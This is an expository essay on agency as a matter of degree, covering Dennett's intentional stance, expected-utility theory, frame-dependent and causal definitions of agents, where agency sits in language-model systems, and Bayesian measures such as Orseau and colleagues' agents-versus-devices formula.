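# Degrees of agency, from rocks to ideal expected-utility maximisers

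## What the scale is and what lies at its two ends

Agency is the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Many philosophers, economists and AI developers treat it as a matter of degree. A rock is at the bottom of the scale, because its behaviour can be explained without reference to a goal. An idealised agent that always picks the action with the best expected result is at the top. Animals, people and machines fall somewhere between.

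People place things on this scale for practical reasons. An engineer who wants to predict a machine's behaviour must decide whether to study its parts or ask what it is trying to achieve. Someone assessing the safety of an AI system needs to know whether it will try other ways to reach a goal after the first one fails. How much moral concern a thing deserves depends partly on whether it has aims of its own, which can go well or badly for it.

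Five cases cover most of the range. Most people would rank them in this order, from least agency to most: a rock, a thermostat that switches a boiler on and off, a chess program, a language-model agent (a language model run in a loop with tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks), and a person. The middle of that ranking feels less secure than the bottom. The chess program pursues a single aim with a skill no person can match, while the language-model agent takes on almost any aim a user types in, and it isn't obvious which shows more agency.

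An agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can usefully explain by the goals it pursues. A goal is an outcome that the system's behaviour tends to bring about across a range of circumstances. A policy is the complete rule for what a system does in each situation. The thermostat's policy fits on one line (boiler on below 20 degrees, off above), but a chess program's policy assigns a move to every position it could meet, which is too many to write out. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. Goal-directedness is the part of agency that concerns pursuing a goal, as distinct from the ability to reach it. A weak chess program and a strong one both aim at checkmate, but the weak one reaches it less often.

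### Three ways to predict a thing

The definition of an agent by what an observer can usefully explain comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) imagines someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance, which means learning the state of every component and applying the laws of physics. This would work in principle but take a hopeless amount of labour. The player could instead take the design stance, which means assuming that the machine works as its makers intended and following the program through. Or the player could take the intentional stance, which means treating the machine as a rational agent that has information about the board and wants to win, working out its best move, and expecting it to make that move. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too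 complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent could rely only on the intentional stance.

The easier stances rest on more assumptions. A design-stance prediction fails when the computer breaks down. An intentional-stance prediction also fails when the computer works as designed but the design is poor, so that it overlooks a move any decent player would find. Dennett regarded the choice of stance as pragmatic. The same person might use the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

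In 1971 Dennett left open whether the computer really had beliefs and desires. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and argued that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". This seems to make everything a believer, a problem Dennett raised himself with the example of a lectern. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does, so the lectern would count as a believer, and so would a rock.

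Dennett replies that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern doesn't help us predict what it will do. We already knew that it would do nothing, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The mathematical version of this trick is the claim that any behaviour maximises some utility function. So a rock is at the bottom of the scale because describing it in terms of goals doesn't help us predict its behaviour, even though such a description is possible.

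Describing a thermostat as having beliefs is of some use. A tenant who knows nothing about the wiring can correctly predict that the boiler will switch off once the thermostat "thinks" the room is warm enough, though an engineer doesn't need the description. Dennett called the thermostat about as degenerate an intentional system as could hold anyone's attention. One might grant it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but even these are too generous, because nothing in the device is specifically about heat. The same mechanism, attached to different inputs and outputs, would regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train.

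Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat in stages. It gets an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. Later it chooses its own fuel and buys from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for any other job, and makes its internal states more definitely about heat and about this room. Dennett found no "magic moment" in the passage from the simple thermostat to a system that really represents the world around it. A thermostat and a person differ in degree, but the difference is so large that understanding one gives very little help in understanding the other.

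This is a good argument for thinking of agency as a scale. Dennett's improved thermostat is higher on that scale because it has richer connections to its surroundings and can do more things. It does not choose any more consistently than the original, which already made no mistakes in its one small task.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett shared much of this approach but was less willing to count the thermostat as an agent. His *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposed a "unity condition", under which talk of goals is justified when it brings together behaviours that a mechanical account would leave unconnected. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and it is hard to believe that physiology alone would reveal what only those behaviours have in common. A single mechanism explains everything a simple thermostat does, so its behaviours are already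 connected without mentioning a goal. Agency can still come in degrees on Bennett's test, and the five cases stay in the same order, but the point where agency begins moves up and the thermostat may fall below it.

A more serious worry is that the whole scale depends on who is looking. Robert Nozick raised this with Dennett by imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from the physics of particles. They would see a person as an engineer sees a thermostat, so people might not count as agents from their point of view. Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, yet fail to see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

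Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. The human overhears one side of a telephone call, in which a woman learns that her husband is bringing the boss to dinner and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour, carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating the path of every vehicle on the way, and has no idea how the human did it. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact about the system. If it weren't, a system's place on the scale could hardly support a safety assessment.

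### The top of the scale

At the other end is the expected-utility maximiser, a system that always takes the action whose probability-weighted utility is highest. To find the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that action, and add up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

An expected-utility maximiser needs a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, as well as a ranking of outcomes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 in any weather, while leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the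 three outcomes are instead worth 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 where such numbers could come from. They looked at preferences among lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and laid down four axioms:

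- Completeness: for any two options, the system prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between a worse option A and a better option C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when both come mixed with the same chance of the same third thing. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss for tea or water to a coin toss for coffee or water.

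All four axioms are open to dispute. Completeness requires an agent to prefer one option or be indifferent, even when the choice is between, say, teaching two more people to read and letting two more people live to sixty. Many philosophers doubt that rationality demands this. Continuity looks wrong to people who insist they would never risk their lives for ten dollars. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite the small chance of being killed.

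Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a system's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the system can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof of the theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4, covering both the existence and the uniqueness of the utility function.

The encyclopedia's example shows how to derive utilities from choices. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam is given a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. The traveller then chooses between a guaranteed holiday in Bangkok and a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and the probability is varied until the traveller has no preference. If this happens at 3/4, the lottery's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75, so Bangkok's utility is also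 0.75.

We can now predict the traveller's other choices. If the chance of Cardiff rises to 0.8, the gamble is worth 0.8 and the traveller should take it, but at 0.7 the traveller should keep the sure thing. If a traveller was indifferent at 3/4 and yet turned down the gamble at 0.8, no utility function would fit their preferences.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and leave every decision unchanged, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. For the same reason, nobody can compare the numbers across systems, so a large utility doesn't indicate a high degree of agency. Two travellers with identical preferences might differ greatly in how much they care: one might long to visit Cardiff, while the other finds all three cities dull and Cardiff the least bad.

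Unlike lotteries, most decisions don't come with known probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has to judge how likely bad weather is and how far to trust the statistics. Leonard Savage addressed this problem in 1954 by proving, from a longer and more demanding set of axioms, that preferences among actions can determine both a utility function and a probability function. Decision theorists usually interpret these as the agent's desires and beliefs.

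These theorems are about how an agent's choices can be represented, not what goes on inside the agent. The traveller may choose holidays by gut feeling, without using any numbers, and still choose exactly as a maximiser would. Conversely, a program could calculate expected utilities at every step but make errors that lead to choices no single utility function fits. Several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have also argued that being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one. A theorist who can represent someone as maximising expected utility with orderly beliefs can also represent the same person as failing to maximise it with disorderly beliefs. We cannot tell from choices alone which description is true, so a defender of the first needs some other reason to prefer it.

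The top of the scale is also an ideal in that no physical system can reach it, since none has the time or memory to weigh every possible future. It fits a little awkwardly with the bottom of the scale, because the axioms concern only whether preferences are coherent, and a system with two available actions and one simple preference can easily satisfy them. In Dennett's account, a person ranks above a thermostat because of range and responsiveness, which the axioms don't cover. Anyone who places a system "higher" on the scale ought to say whether they mean that its preferences are more coherent or that it has greater range and responsiveness.

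### Intentions, reasons and simpler agents

Philosophers of action have mostly started with people, who are at neither end of the scale. The standard conception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, ties agency to intentional action, and intentional action to acting for a reason. A woman who turns on the light and so alerts a burglar has acted, because she meant to turn on the light. Alerting the burglar is also something she did, though she didn't intend to.

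Davidson's work supplied a causal theory to go with this, on which a movement is an intentional action when the agent's desires, beliefs or intentions cause it in the right way. Davidson's example of a climber shows why "in the right way" is needed. The climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and forms the intention to let go. The intention so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His intention has caused the movement it was about, but he did not let go on purpose, and arguably he did not act at all.

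By this standard the person is an agent and the rock and thermostat are not. The verdict on the chess program and the language-model agent depends on what it takes to have a belief or a desire. Someone who follows Dennett can attribute both to a machine if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Most defenders of the causal theory are realists, who also require internal states with the right representational content, and for them the question is open. Davidson himself argued in 1982 that only humans have the required attitudes, because having them requires language. That criterion is much less useful for excluding machines that converse fluently.

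Critics usually object that the standard account of agency is too demanding. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary kinds. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues offered a positive account of elementary agency, which they called minimal agency. Their agent is a unified thing, distinguishable from its environment, that regulates its own exchanges with that environment according to some goal or norm. A bacterium qualifies because its goal is its own continued existence, though it has no mental representation of that goal. But they also required a metabolism that maintains the organism, and on that ground they denied even minimal agency to artificial systems. Less demanding accounts therefore do not simply lower the cutoff on a single ranking, since this one places a bacterium above a champion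 chess computer.

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton give a thin account of agency on which machines qualify more easily. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), they look for a cluster of capacities that a system can have to varying degrees, including representing its surroundings, directing resources towards goals, choosing by expected value, planning, and learning from the gap between what it expected and what happened. A sponge larva has a little of this, since it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. So does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts up when dust has gathered. A speck of dust blown about the same room might trace a similar path, but a task explains only the vacuum cleaner's path.

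The definition of an agent as a system whose behaviour can usefully be explained in terms of goals is one of these thin accounts. Anscombe and Davidson's account can still be correct as a description of one demanding kind of agency, found in people and perhaps in few other things, with simpler kinds below it.

People often associate agency with intelligence, consciousness and freedom from outside constraint, but it is distinct from all three. Intelligence, the ability to solve a wide range of problems, helps an agent reach its goals, but a system such as AlphaFold can solve the hard problem of predicting protein structures without taking any action beyond the prediction, as Chai and Railton note. Consciousness is also separate, since in Dennett's chess example a player who takes the intentional stance towards a computer makes the same predictions whether or not the computer is aware of anything.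 Freedom from outside constraint is the hardest of the three to distinguish from agency. The entry on agency at LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI, says that a child with no freedom to act lacks agency for external reasons, while a rock lacks it for internal ones. But if agency is a capacity, the child already has it and lacks only the opportunity to use it.

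## Deciding what counts as the system

The word "thermostat" can mean the small box on the wall, the box plus the boiler it controls, or the box plus the engineers who would redesign it if it stopped working. An observer who wants to place a thermostat on the scale has to pick one of these systems first, then decide what will count as an action, a goal and a change in behaviour. Together these choices make up the observer's frame. Changing the frame alone can turn an agent into a non-agent, so two people who disagree about a placement may have different systems in mind.

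### Four conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, rest their account of minimal agency on three conditions. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, divide the last of them in two, which gives a list of four:

- Boundary: something separates the system from its surroundings.
- Source of action: the system does things itself, and doesn't merely undergo what its surroundings do to it.
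- Goal: the system has goals or norms that regulate its dealings with its surroundings.
- Adaptivity: the system adjusts what it does, in response to what it takes in, so as to pursue those goals.

Barandiaran and colleagues gave examples of what the conditions exclude. Gas in a container has no boundary of its own, because only the container holds it together. A kitten has a boundary and needs warmth, but when its mother warms it, the mother is the one acting. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease start inside the person but serve no goal.

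Abel and his co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that checking any of the four conditions first requires a choice that the system doesn't determine. For the boundary, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person's stick may count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network, or around only the last few layers, so that the earlier layers become part of the environment. Nan Jiang showed that this choice can change which available policy is best for the program.

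The source of an action is also open to interpretation. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, one could treat falling as the wall's own action, though the energy came from the ball and its operator. Deciding where an action starts requires a causal model, and someone has to choose the model's variables.

Any behaviour fits some goal, as Dennett's lectern example showed. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems with numerical rewards, meet this problem when they try to infer a reward from behaviour. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. To get a more informative answer, they have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

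Whether a system is adaptive depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat switches the boiler on when the room cools, so its output adapts to the temperature. But its rule never changes, and someone who reserves "adaptive" for systems that revise their rules will say the thermostat isn't adaptive.

These arguments vary in strength. The boundary argument mostly shows that different boundaries pick out different systems, which is no more surprising than a car weighing more with its passengers in it. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and also rely on the other conditions. The argument about goals is much weaker under Dennett's test of whether a goal helps to predict behaviour. Adaptivity is the most troublesome case, because both readings of the thermostat are natural and they give opposite answers.

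### A causal test for agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter, experimentally testable reading of adaptivity. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way.

Suppose someone replaces the boiler with an air conditioner on the same wire. The box on the wall fails the test by itself, because it switches on the air conditioner when the room drops below 20 degrees and leaves it on as the room gets colder. The box together with its design process passes, because designers who knew that the device would cool the room would have made the box switch it on above 20 degrees instead. The hardware is the same in both cases, so the result depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process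 that creates them.

A rock doesn't become an agent when we widen the system to include the process that shaped it. Suppose a river has worn a rock to the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the river would still have left the rock the same size and shape. A plumber who chose the rock to block the pipe would have chosen a larger one, but then all the agency is the plumber's.

A chess program that learned by playing against itself behaves like the thermostat. If the rules changed so that the checkmated player won, a person who heard about the change would immediately start trying to get checkmated, but the finished program would keep checkmating its opponents until somebody retrained it. So the training process counts as an agent, but the frozen policy it produces doesn't.

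An example with a mouse turns the causal test into a full procedure. The mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. Choosing to go right therefore yields cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing to go left yields it with probability 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese should choose to go right.

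The experimenter changes one feature of this world at a time and gives the mouse enough runs to learn about the change. If the cheese is usually on the left, going left becomes the better choice. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, it should set off to the left to arrive on the right. A mouse that makes these switches is choosing its direction for the sake of a later outcome.

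The experimenter finds out what that something is by cutting causal links. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice when the chance of cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. If it stops adjusting to the location of the cheese as well when its choice of direction no longer affects where it goes, its earlier adjustments were for the sake of their consequences. The procedure labels the direction as a decision and the cheese as the goal.

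Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram of decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent always chooses optimally, so the guarantee covers only systems at the top of the scale. With weaker assumptions the procedure can still find decisions, but it may also mislabel other things as decisions.

The result also depends on which variables are in the model. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal, and the mouse appears to want the right-hand square for its own sake. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because he likes green grass. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, even though he can still walk around the garden.

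A poor choice of variables can lead a safety analysis to the wrong conclusion. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward that each action will bring, and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. An analyst might model the critic as the only agent and the actor as a mechanism. Because the critic's goal is to make accurate estimates, the analyst would wrongly conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward. With the full set of variables, the procedure finds two agents with different goals. A coarser model that leaves out the critic's estimates shows a single agent pursuing reward. Kenton and colleagues regard these last two descriptions as accurate at different levels of detail.

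### Is agency arbitrary, or relative like velocity?

Abel and colleagues call the commitments that make up a frame "arbitrary", but their examples don't show that every choice of frame is as good as any other. Agency depends on a frame in much the same way as velocity does. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and both speeds can be measured. Similarly, once two observers agree on the boundary, the variables and what counts as a change of policy, an experiment can settle whether the thermostat is an agent.

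The comparison is imperfect because physics has a formula for converting a velocity from one frame to another, and there is no such formula for agency. Some frames for agency are still clearly worse than others. For example, an observer who leaves the cheese out of the model will wrongly predict that the mouse will keep heading right after the cheese has moved.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a genuine agent must define its own boundary rather than depend on an observer to draw it. A living cell does this by producing the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because people find it convenient to group them. If an agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would be an agent too and would need another observer, and so on without end.

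That regress is less damaging than it looks. An astronomer can pick out a planetary system without anyone first picking out the astronomer. Abel and colleagues make a claim about how observers attribute agency, which leaves open what made the observers individuals. The self-made boundary is still a good reason to prefer one frame over another, at least for organisms. It doesn't permanently exclude machines either, since the definition in *Defining Agency* requires an organisation that helps to sustain itself and doesn't restrict this to living things.

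Abel and colleagues leave the choice of frame open but suggest that Dennett's test could become a formal rule for preferring the frame that gives goals the most predictive or explanatory power. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that matter to the question, that someone could measure and change, and whose values don't rule each other out by definition.

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea look at where a system's guidance comes from. They compare two swimmers moving steadily away from a beach, one carried by a rip current and the other getting away from noisy children. The second swimmer is acting as an agent because the guidance comes from the swimmer's own wants. Similarly, a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, but the gravity that guides it lies outside the rock. A bacterium that steers its own flagellum has at least some agency. To apply this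 idea, we can ask what would put a system back on course after a disturbance, and whether that thing lies inside the proposed boundary.

These rules can disagree. Attributing goals to a chess program predicts its moves very well, but the program does nothing to maintain a boundary of its own. The best rule probably depends on the purpose of the question. A safety assessor needs to know what the system will do, which favours the frame that predicts best. Someone asking whether things can go well or badly for the system itself has more reason to care whether it maintains itself. Trying several reasonable frames is useful in either case. A rock doesn't count as an agent under any of them and a person does under nearly all, so their placements are more secure than the thermostat's.

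### Which part of a language model is the agent?

A person's skin is an obvious boundary, but a language model has no equivalent. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, divides a typical task-performing agent into a neural network with its trained weights, a system prompt (fixed text that precedes every request), code that runs the tools the network requests, code that extracts the final answer, and a grader that scores that answer. Engineers call the fixed parts around the network the scaffold.

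Suppose a firm uses such an agent to buy printer paper at the lowest price whenever stocks run low. Which part of the agent has the goal of buying cheap paper?

The trained network is a poor candidate for the system, because the same weights are used to write sonnets for one person and debug code for another at the same moment. Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in *Claude's Right to Die?*, argue that if anything here has beliefs and desires, it is the instance of the model within a single conversation. Unlike one person doing two jobs, two instances of Anthropic's Claude don't share what they learn. With different prompts, one instance can act like a thoughtful research assistant and another like a political zealot. Goldstein and Lederman add that instances have competed ruthlessly in prisoner's dilemma tournaments, but those tournaments mixed models from several companies, so they are weaker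 evidence about copies of the same model.

The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip often handles many conversations at once. Chalmers therefore argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory. He calls it a "quasi-agent", which leaves open whether it has a mind.

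The two conversation-based views disagree when a service switches to a different network partway through a conversation. Chalmers thinks the same entity continues, because the new network takes over the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, think a new one begins, because the new network receives the text but not the internal states behind it. Those states can include a plan for what to write next. When Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and researchers found a representation of "rabbit" active before it had written any of the second line. If another network had taken over after "His hunger", it might have ended the line with "habit". After a switch, the new network would still have any goals written in the conversation, but it might not follow a plan the old one hadn't written down.

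The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the continuing conversation partner is an illusion even without a switch, because little more than the transcript connects one step of processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also carries forward much information from its earlier processing. In Llama 3 70B, which is small by current standards, a prediction at the 101st position draws on 64,000 separate streams of information from earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). Some of these streams carry plans like the one for "rabbit". If Birch were right, nothing would last long enough to want cheap paper, although a prediction based on that goal might still come true.

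The character the network plays is another candidate. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus described language models as simulators that can produce a physician or a Shakespearean villain, depending on the text. On this view the network isn't an agent, and its characters seem too short-lived to have much agency. Marks and colleagues (2026) have since argued that later training concentrates the network on one character, the helpful assistant, which recurs across conversations. Keeling and Street (2026) dispute Birch's view that such characters exist only in the user's mind.

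There is also evidence that a model's preferences belong to the character. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues, who found an internal signal that tracks how much a model favours a task. With the default assistant, the signal is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the same network plays an "evil" character, the signal for phishing becomes strong. If the character is the agent, the firm's buyer wants to be helpful and buys paper only as a way of helping. A safety test of the assistant may also reveal little about what the same weights would do in another role.

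None of these candidates fits the firm's agent well, because the agent has to remember the paper for months. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) locates an agent's identity in the scaffold, including its conversation history, stored memories, retrieved documents and policy settings. A stored commitment, such as protecting privacy, affects what the agent does only when something brings it into the text that the network is processing. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) likewise allows that an agent's goals may be in the weights, in the current text or in external memory, so an agent might keep its history when its owner replaces the network.

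This wider boundary fits the printer-paper case best, and the term "language-model agent" implies it. It is also consistent with Goldstein and Lederman's reasoning. They confine an agent to one conversation because the next instance won't remember that conversation, but with a memory file, the next instance has a record of it.

The wider boundary can also change the result of the causal test. Like the chess program's policy, the network's weights are frozen, so on the strict reading the network alone is probably not an agent. But if the usual supplier starts charging for delivery and this is noted in the agent's memory, the agent may well order elsewhere. If the memory is part of the system, the system has changed its policy because its actions have new effects, whereas if the system is only the weights, a fixed rule has responded to a new input, as the thermostat does.

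The boundary could be wider still if the firm added a second agent to check invoices and a third to forecast demand. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* considers groups and human-machine systems that contain people. It argues that the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues can support treating these as autonomous agents, but that accounts of agency based on intention can't. Teams made up only of software go beyond these cases, and the causal test handles them badly. When Kenton and colleagues applied their procedure to a human and a robot with exactly the same goal, it assigned all the decisions to a single agent, which they count as an error. Three programs that all aim to keep the firm's paper costs down would probably come out as one agent too. That may be the right answer for predicting what the firm will order, but it would be of little use for finding out which program placed a bad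 order.

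## Scoring behaviour by how well a goal predicts it

An observer who has decided where a system ends and what counts as its actions can apply Dennett's test by checking whether a goal helps to predict what the system does. Researchers have built two numerical measures for this. One gives the probability that a system is an agent, and the other gives the margin by which a goal predicts behaviour better than guesswork. Both must allow for the fact that somebody can write down a goal that fits any given behaviour perfectly.

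### A goal for every behaviour

Dennett made this point with a lectern that wants to stay where it is. The general version takes one line. Let h stand for everything that has happened so far and a for an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system's policy takes action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the system maximises U perfectly. Every policy has a utility function like this. A rock maximises "behave like this rock", and a miswired thermostat that heats the room on hot days maximises "behave like this thermostat".

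In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) used this construction against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument is that a very capable system won't make choices that leave it worse off for certain, so we can model it as an expected-utility maximiser, and expected-utility maximisers are dangerous because they pursue their goals relentlessly. Shah objected to the last step. A robot that only twitches is also an expected-utility maximiser, and so is a program that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A. Nobody can exploit either, and neither has a goal in any ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* still argues that highly intelligent systems with goals are dangerous, but that argument requires evidence that a system has goals, beyond the fact that a utility function fits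 its behaviour.

This may seem to contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which does rule some preferences out. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff, no utility function over cities fits. But the construction assigns utility to whole histories, and no history happens twice, so an observer can always say that the traveller wanted exactly that sequence of trips. Shah notes that the theorem has more content when outcomes are snapshots of the world, though snapshots can't capture everything we care about. (A snapshot of a rich man doesn't show whether he stole the money.)

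U is as complicated as the behaviour it should explain, which is a reason to give simple goals more credit. For a chess program, U would list a move for every position, while "checkmate the opponent" takes three words. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling a goal. To predict the twitching robot, a program only needs to print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that modelled the whole world and worked out which action best served the goal of twitching in exactly this way would be longer and no more accurate. Simple goals also carry over to new surroundings. In an example from *Goals and short descriptions* (2020), a reward for reaching the exit square works in both a small maze and a large one, whereas a list of turns gets longer as the maze grows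 and is useless in the next maze.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator. That hardly matters for a chess program, but both descriptions of a thermostat are so short that the choice of language could decide the result. The *Comment* also allows a looser standard, by which a system seems goal-directed to someone if they can predict it best by modelling it as having a goal. Shah replied that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and that this is no reason to fear that laptops will take over the world. To give everyone the same answer, a measure therefore has to fix the competing explanations in advance.

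### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set two families of explanation against each other. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a goal plus a tendency to choose the best action for reaching it. Within each family, the observer gives every candidate a weight in advance, works out how probable each candidate makes the observed actions, and takes the weighted average. Statisticians call such an average a mixture. If the two families start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

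P(agent given the behaviour) = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability of the observed actions under the mixture of goals and D is their probability under the mixture of devices.

Both families allow for mistakes. An agent with error rate ε picks a best action with probability 1 − ε, and the formula averages over every error rate from 0 to 1.

The averaging keeps empty goals from adding much to the score. A goal that makes every action equally good gives them all the same probability, so it gets no credit when one of them happens. A tailor-made goal like U predicts the behaviour perfectly, but there are so many equally elaborate goals that each can have only a tiny weight.

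Orseau and colleagues apply the idea informally to three of Dennett's examples. Someone who says that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the simpler account. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays strong Go without searching ahead, is as reactive as a thermostat, but describing its mechanism would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. By the same reasoning, a chess program is clearly an agent.

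They then tested the formula on a triangle moving around a walled grid that contained four balloons. The candidate goals were to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. The candidate devices reacted only to what was directly ahead and to their own last move, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules. The table shows the surprise of each path under each family, measured in nats as the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability. Lower surprise means a better prediction, and a path with one nat less surprise is about 2.7 times as probable.

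| Path | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the blue balloon was so hard to reach by accident that the agent reading still scored much better than the device reading. For the path that changed direction, Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, with a probability that shrank over time. Without that allowance, surprise under the agent reading rose to 92.1, and the device reading would have scored better. Any measure meant for people needs a similar allowance, since a person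 walking to the station may well turn back for an umbrella.

The random path shows a weakness of comparing only two families. Assigning equal probability to each of the four moves would give a surprise of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, lower than either family's. The formula still gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, but this means only that the device family explained the path better than the other family did.

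As a smaller example of where the numbers come from, suppose the triangle moves right ten times. Each time, the square ahead is empty, the triangle's previous move was also to the right, and moving right is the single best move towards the red balloon.

Under the agent reading, the first move has a probability of 1/2, because every error rate is equally likely before any evidence comes in. After one correct move the next has a probability of 2/3, then 3/4, and so on up to 10/11. These multiply to 1/11. Red is one of four equally weighted goals, so the agent family's score is 1/44. (The other three goals add almost nothing if their balloons are elsewhere, so we can ignore them.)

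Under the device reading, the first move has a probability of 1/4, since the rule could prescribe any of the four directions. The later ones have probabilities of 2/5, 3/6 and so on up to 10/13, and the product is 6/1716, or 1/286. The probability of agency is therefore

(1/44) / (1/44 + 6/1716) ≈ 0.87.

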